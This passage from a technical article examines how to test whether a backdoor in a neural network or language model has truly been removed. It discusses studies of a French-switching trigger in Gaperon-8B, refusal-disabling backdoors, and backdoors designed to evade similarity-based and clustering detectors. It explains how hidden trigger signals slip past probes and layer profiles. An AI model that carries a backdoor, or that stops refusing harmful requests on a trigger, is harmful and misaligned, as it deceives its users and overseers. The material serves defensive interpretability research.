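Every test in the table except the last requires the trigger, which most users don't have.

| Doubt | Test | Comparison needed |
|---|---|---|
| Does the original trigger still produce the attacker's answer? | ASR | a clean model on the same inputs |
| Does the trigger cause other errors? | accuracy or task performance with the trigger | a clean model with the same trigger |
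| Do hidden layers still respond as they did in the backdoored model? | BEC for each layer | an exactly purified model, as well as a clean one |
| Can an attacker use what remains without changing the weights? | modified triggers | a clean model, with the same limit on changes |
| Could later training bring the backdoor back? | relearning from a few poisoned inputs | a clean model with the same training |
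| Did the repair damage normal behaviour? | clean accuracy for each class | a model trained on clean data |

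## When does a layer-by-layer comparison mislead?

A trigger can control a model's output while hardly changing the score plotted in a layer profile. This can happen even if the researcher computed the score correctly, because the trigger's signal lies in a direction that barely affects the score. The best-documented example is the French backdoor in Gaperon-8B.

### French output from states that look English

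Gaperon-8B has 32 layers and hidden states of 4,096 numbers. During its original training, its developers planted a harmless backdoor that switches its output from English to French after a nine-token Latin trigger. In *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026) traced how the backdoor works. For each of 100 prompts, they subtracted the model's average score for a set of English tokens from its average score for a set of French ones. The median difference was −0.7 without the trigger and 5.5 with it.

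At each layer they also trained a probe, a simple classifier that uses the hidden state to estimate whether the text is French or English. On ordinary French text, the probes gave French a high probability at every layer. On English text with the trigger, they gave French a probability near zero through most of the middle and late layers, most clearly from layer 17 to layer 26. The probability rose to almost 1 only at the last layer. Someone who saw only these results would conclude that the trigger has no effect before the last layer.

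Kulumba and colleagues ran the same prompts with random noise in place of the trigger's input vectors, which stops the switch to French. They then replaced the last token's hidden state in the triggered run with the one from this corrupted run, one layer at a time. Replacing it at any single layer eliminated the preference for French. This is almost guaranteed at the last layer, because the output head uses only this state. The result is informative in the middle layers, because later attention steps could have retrieved the signal again from the other trigger tokens.

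They also copied states the other way, from the triggered run into the corrupted one, and measured how much of the French preference returned:

recovery = (patched score − corrupted score) / (triggered score − corrupted score)

Recovery is the share of the gap between the corrupted and triggered scores that a copied state restores. If the corrupted score is −0.9, the triggered score is 5.5 and a copied state brings the score to 3.1, recovery is 4 / 6.4 = 63%. Recovery from copying the last token's state climbed steeply between layers 3 and 7, so attention gathers the trigger into that token in those layers. No single attention head there accounted for more than about 3%. Copying only the output of the last layer's feed-forward network recovered about 62%, far more than any other component. The middle layers seem mainly to pass the signal along.

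Kulumba and colleagues' geometric analysis only weakly supports their description of the signal in the middle layers as perpendicular to the model's natural French direction. They estimated the French direction from 30 pairs of translated sentences, and the pairs gave a consistent direction only in layers 0 to 5. In the layers where the signal is hidden, there was no stable French direction for it to be perpendicular to. The replacement experiments don't depend on that direction, so they are better evidence that the signal is present where the probes miss it.

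### A large signal and a small change in cosine

A similar failure can occur with cosine similarity. Suppose each of the 4,096 numbers in a hidden state varies around zero with a standard deviation of 1, independently of the others. The state then has a length of about √4,096 = 64. If a trigger adds a shift of length 8 in a direction r perpendicular to the state, the cosine similarity between the states with and without the trigger is

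64 / √(64² + 8²) = 64 / 64.5 = 0.992

The trigger turns the state by only 7 degrees, so a layer profile would show almost no effect. Along r, however, clean states have a standard deviation of 1, so the shift is eight standard deviations. A later layer that uses this direction could separate triggered inputs from clean ones almost without error. If the head gave French tokens a weight of 1 along r, the shift would raise their scores by 8, more than the rise of about 6 that Kulumba and colleagues measured.

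Comparing the hidden state with a fixed reference doesn't help if r is also perpendicular to that reference. A similarity of 0.300 would fall only to 0.298, and the large component that real hidden states share would make the shift even harder to detect. Measuring the change that the trigger activates would reveal the shift, but this requires having the trigger.

Trained networks can represent equally important information with very different strength. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a small network that learned to classify two features of its input perfectly, one simple and one complex. In its last hidden layer, the simple feature accounted for over 50% of the variation and the complex one for about 5%. When the researchers compared networks by which inputs each treats as similar, the network that computed both features looked very much like one that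 computed only the simple feature. Comparisons using cosine similarity had similar biases.

Lampinen and colleagues found that features that are rare in the training data tend to account for less of the variation in a model's hidden states. They did not test backdoors, but a trigger is rare, so a backdoored model could look like a benign one in a layer-by-layer comparison. Many triggers instead dominate the hidden state, which is why so many detectors work.

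### Backdoors that use ordinary components

Three months before the Gaperon-8B study, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues investigated whether the French and German triggers use model components of their own in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026). They tested Gaperon models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters. They found the attention heads that respond to a trigger by comparing it with fake Latin triggers of the same length, and the heads that represent the output language by comparing English passages with their translations, without triggers. They then took the ten strongest heads from each search and computed the Jaccard index, which is the number of heads on both lists divided by the number on at least one.

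For French in the 8-billion-parameter model, the lists shared five of 15 different heads, so the index was 5/15 = 0.33. For German, it was 0.43. Across all models and both languages, the index ranged from 0.18 to 0.43, compared with less than 0.01 for random lists. In each model, the shared head with the strongest effect also produced more similar outputs for a trigger and ordinary text in the same language than for two different languages.

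Lasnier and colleagues conclude that the triggers take over existing language components, so searching for abnormal activity can miss them. Their evidence for French is incomplete. Disabling the shared heads made German text harder for the models to predict, but had no significant effect on French in the two larger models. The researchers suggest that these models saw so much French in training that they have other ways to process it.

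The two studies are consistent if the trigger's signal reaches the language components late. In the 8-billion-parameter model, three heads that stand out for both the French trigger and ordinary French are in layers 27 and 30, just after the layers where the probes detect only English. A defender looking for French would find none in the middle layers and plenty in the late layers, where ordinary components produce it much as they would if a user asked for a translation.

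The trigger still leaves a trace. Antoun and colleagues found features at layer 15 of the same model that separate triggered prompts from other text almost perfectly. But they used triggered prompts to choose those features, which a defender without the trigger couldn't do. A detector such as LCF, which compares each jump between layers with the jumps on clean text, might detect the trigger, but it would need to be tested on this model.

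The direction associated with the attacker's goal can be just as uninformative. For *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built roughly 800 backdoored language models, many of which stop refusing harmful requests when a trigger is present. In a companion post, they plotted the length of the refusal direction at each layer for six base models and their backdoored variants. For most of the base models, the backdoored curves almost coincided with the clean one. The others had a slight gap in the middle layers, too small to use for detection. This is less surprising if the direction comes from prompts without a trigger, since a well-made backdoor doesn't change the model's behaviour on those prompts.

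### When triggered and clean states do not separate

Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022) showed in *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses* that attackers can backdoor an image classifier so that triggered and clean images produce similar hidden states. Detectors such as Activation Clustering, which look for a separate group of triggered images within a class, can then fail.

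A classification head always gives the same answer for the same vector, so if a trigger makes a model label a dog as a cat, the final vector for that dog must differ from the vector for the same dog without the trigger. However, the triggered dog's vector can look just like an ordinary cat's, which defeats a defence that compares triggered pictures with clean pictures of the target class. Comparing the same picture with and without the trigger would still reveal a difference, although it may be small if a slight change in the vector is enough to cross the boundary between classes.

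Defences that rely on separation may therefore weaken without failing completely, as DUP did against such attackers. The greater risk is that researchers take a single cluster after a defence as evidence of a repair when the states already formed a single cluster before the defence.

Hiding a backdoor's internal changes can also weaken the backdoor and damage the model. Hughes and colleagues tried to hide the changes on inputs without the trigger. Backdoors that stop a model refusing then had an average attack success rate (ASR) of about 9%, compared with 39% for similar backdoors without the concealment. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the attempt destroyed the backdoor and roughly halved the model's scores on two general tests. Backdoors that make replies negative survived better, with an average ASR of about 68% in the smaller models.

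### Testing whether a difference causes the behaviour

A similarity profile shows a correlation between the trigger and the hidden states. Li and colleagues inferred from such a profile that the trigger makes Llama-2 process harmful requests as benign ones. That may be right, but the model is about to comply in both cases, which could also make the states similar, especially near the output. The similarity would then be a result of the attack rather than its cause.

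Careful choice of inputs can remove some of these confounds. When a backdoor makes a model refuse, comparing the model's own replies with and without the trigger would mostly measure the difference between refusing and answering. To isolate the trigger, *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* places the same ordinary reply after both prompts, so that the two texts differ only in the trigger.

Causal tests go further by changing a hidden state and observing the output. Activation patching copies a state from one run into another. Ablation removes a state or a part of it, for example by setting it to zero or to its average. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain that the direction of copying matters. For a backdoor, the two directions answer different questions:

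- If copying a state from a triggered run into an untriggered one produces the attack, that state is sufficient for it.
- If copying a state from an untriggered run into a triggered one stops the attack, the triggered version of that state was necessary.

Copying a state into an untriggered run and disabling it in a triggered run can lead to different conclusions about whether it matters. If a backdoor works only when two heads have each detected one word of the trigger, copying just one head's triggered output into an untriggered run does nothing, although both heads are necessary. If either head alone can set off the attack, copying either output produces it, but disabling one head changes nothing because the other is enough. Heimersheim and Nanda also describe backup heads that become active only when another head fails, and cite work in which they made up for about 70% of the loss. The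 French heads that Lasnier and colleagues disabled without effect may have had backups of this kind.

Antoun and colleagues found that features can detect a backdoor trigger without controlling the model's response to it. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a hidden state as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. In Gaperon-8B, one feature of the attention output at layer 15 identified the French trigger perfectly, but removing the selected features of that output did not reduce the amount of French. Removing features from the full hidden state at the same layer cut the share of French continuations from 82% to 3%. Adding one such feature to prompts without the trigger produced French 89% of the time.

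An ablation can also fail because the autoencoder was trained on too little triggered text. In the earlier German test, where removing the candidate features had almost no effect, triggered text made up only about 0.02% of the autoencoder's training data. When Antoun and colleagues raised the share to about 1%, removing the features found at the same layer cut German output from 92% to zero.

*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models (2023)* found that conclusions can depend on how the input is corrupted for the baseline run, and gave tentative evidence that some corruption methods make models behave abnormally. Kulumba and colleagues saw this in Gaperon, where random noise produced garbled text in six of the ten cases they inspected. They therefore repeated their main tests with common English words in place of the trigger. At layer 3, copying the last token's state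 recovered 1% of the effect with the noise baseline and 47% with the word baseline. From layer 7 onwards, the two methods agreed to within about three percentage points.

### Patching a defended model

After a successful defence, the trigger no longer produces the attack, so ablation has no attack to stop. A researcher who still has the original backdoored model can instead copy hidden states between the two models. The table shows what this could reveal in the two-layer toy model of film reviews. Each cell gives the output for a triggered negative review, and "positive" means that the attack works.

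| Repair | Repaired model's layer 1 state, copied into the backdoored model | Backdoored model's layer 1 state, copied into the repaired model |
|---|---|---|
| Head ignores the second number | positive | negative |
| Layer 2 sets the second number to 0 | positive | negative |
| Layer 1 sets the second number to 0 | negative | positive |

In the middle column, "positive" means that the repaired model's first layer still sends out the trigger's signal. In the last column, it means that the later layers would still act on that signal if they received it. Each of the three repairs leaves half of the backdoor in place. When a repair removes the signal at its source, the later layers can still respond to any other input that produces the same signal.

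In real models, a negative result from such a test is weak evidence. Fine-tuning may have changed how the repaired model represents information, so a copied state no longer fits. Copying a state from an untriggered run shows whether this mismatch alone disturbs the output. The signal may also pass through several tokens or layers, so copying one state would miss part of it.

A positive result can mislead too, because an artificial state may activate a mechanism that no real input reaches. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted hidden pathways in four language models with up to 7 billion parameters. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt, but some interventions activated them. In one task, the model had to continue a sentence about a king or a queen with "he" or "she", and an intervention succeeded if it switched the answer. Many interventions succeeded only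 because of a planted pathway.

Checking whether the altered state looked normal did not expose these cases. On the pronoun task, two common distance measures identified them with an AUC of 21% to 46%, where guessing gives 50%, so the misleading interventions were, if anything, closer to normal states than the others. Liu and Chen had more success when they limited later neurons to the range seen in normal runs with the same answer and measured how much of the decision disappeared. This test had an AUC of 82% to 100% when a planted pathway pushed single neurons outside their normal range, but only 39% to 70% in the three larger models when every neuron stayed within its range.

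Interventions that an optimiser tunes to succeed are especially prone to this problem. In the pronoun task, 81% to 100% of the optimiser's successes in a model with planted pathways of the detectable kind depended mainly on those pathways. BEEAR also uses an optimiser to find its displacement, so the displacement could work through a different mechanism from the trigger's. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, Liu and Chen found almost no successes that relied on abnormal neuron activity. In unmodified Qwen2.5-7B, however, about 30% of the successes of one restricted type of optimised intervention relied on such activity in a grammar task.

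A repaired model may contain this kind of pathway, since backdoors are designed to be inactive on normal inputs. If copying a hidden state into the model brings the attack back, the later layers can still carry it out, but an attacker may have no input that produces that state. Testing modified triggers would help show whether such an input exists.

*From Approximation to Emergence (2026)* recommends combining several kinds of evidence. Patching should restore the behaviour, ablation should destroy it, a simpler replacement circuit should preserve it, and the effect should carry over to new examples. For a defended model, the new examples should include other prompts and other forms of the trigger, because a patching result applies only to the kinds of input tested. Even then, as Lampinen and colleagues point out, researchers usually intervene on features they have already found by methods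 such as clustering or regression. If those methods miss a weak signal, the causal test will not examine it.
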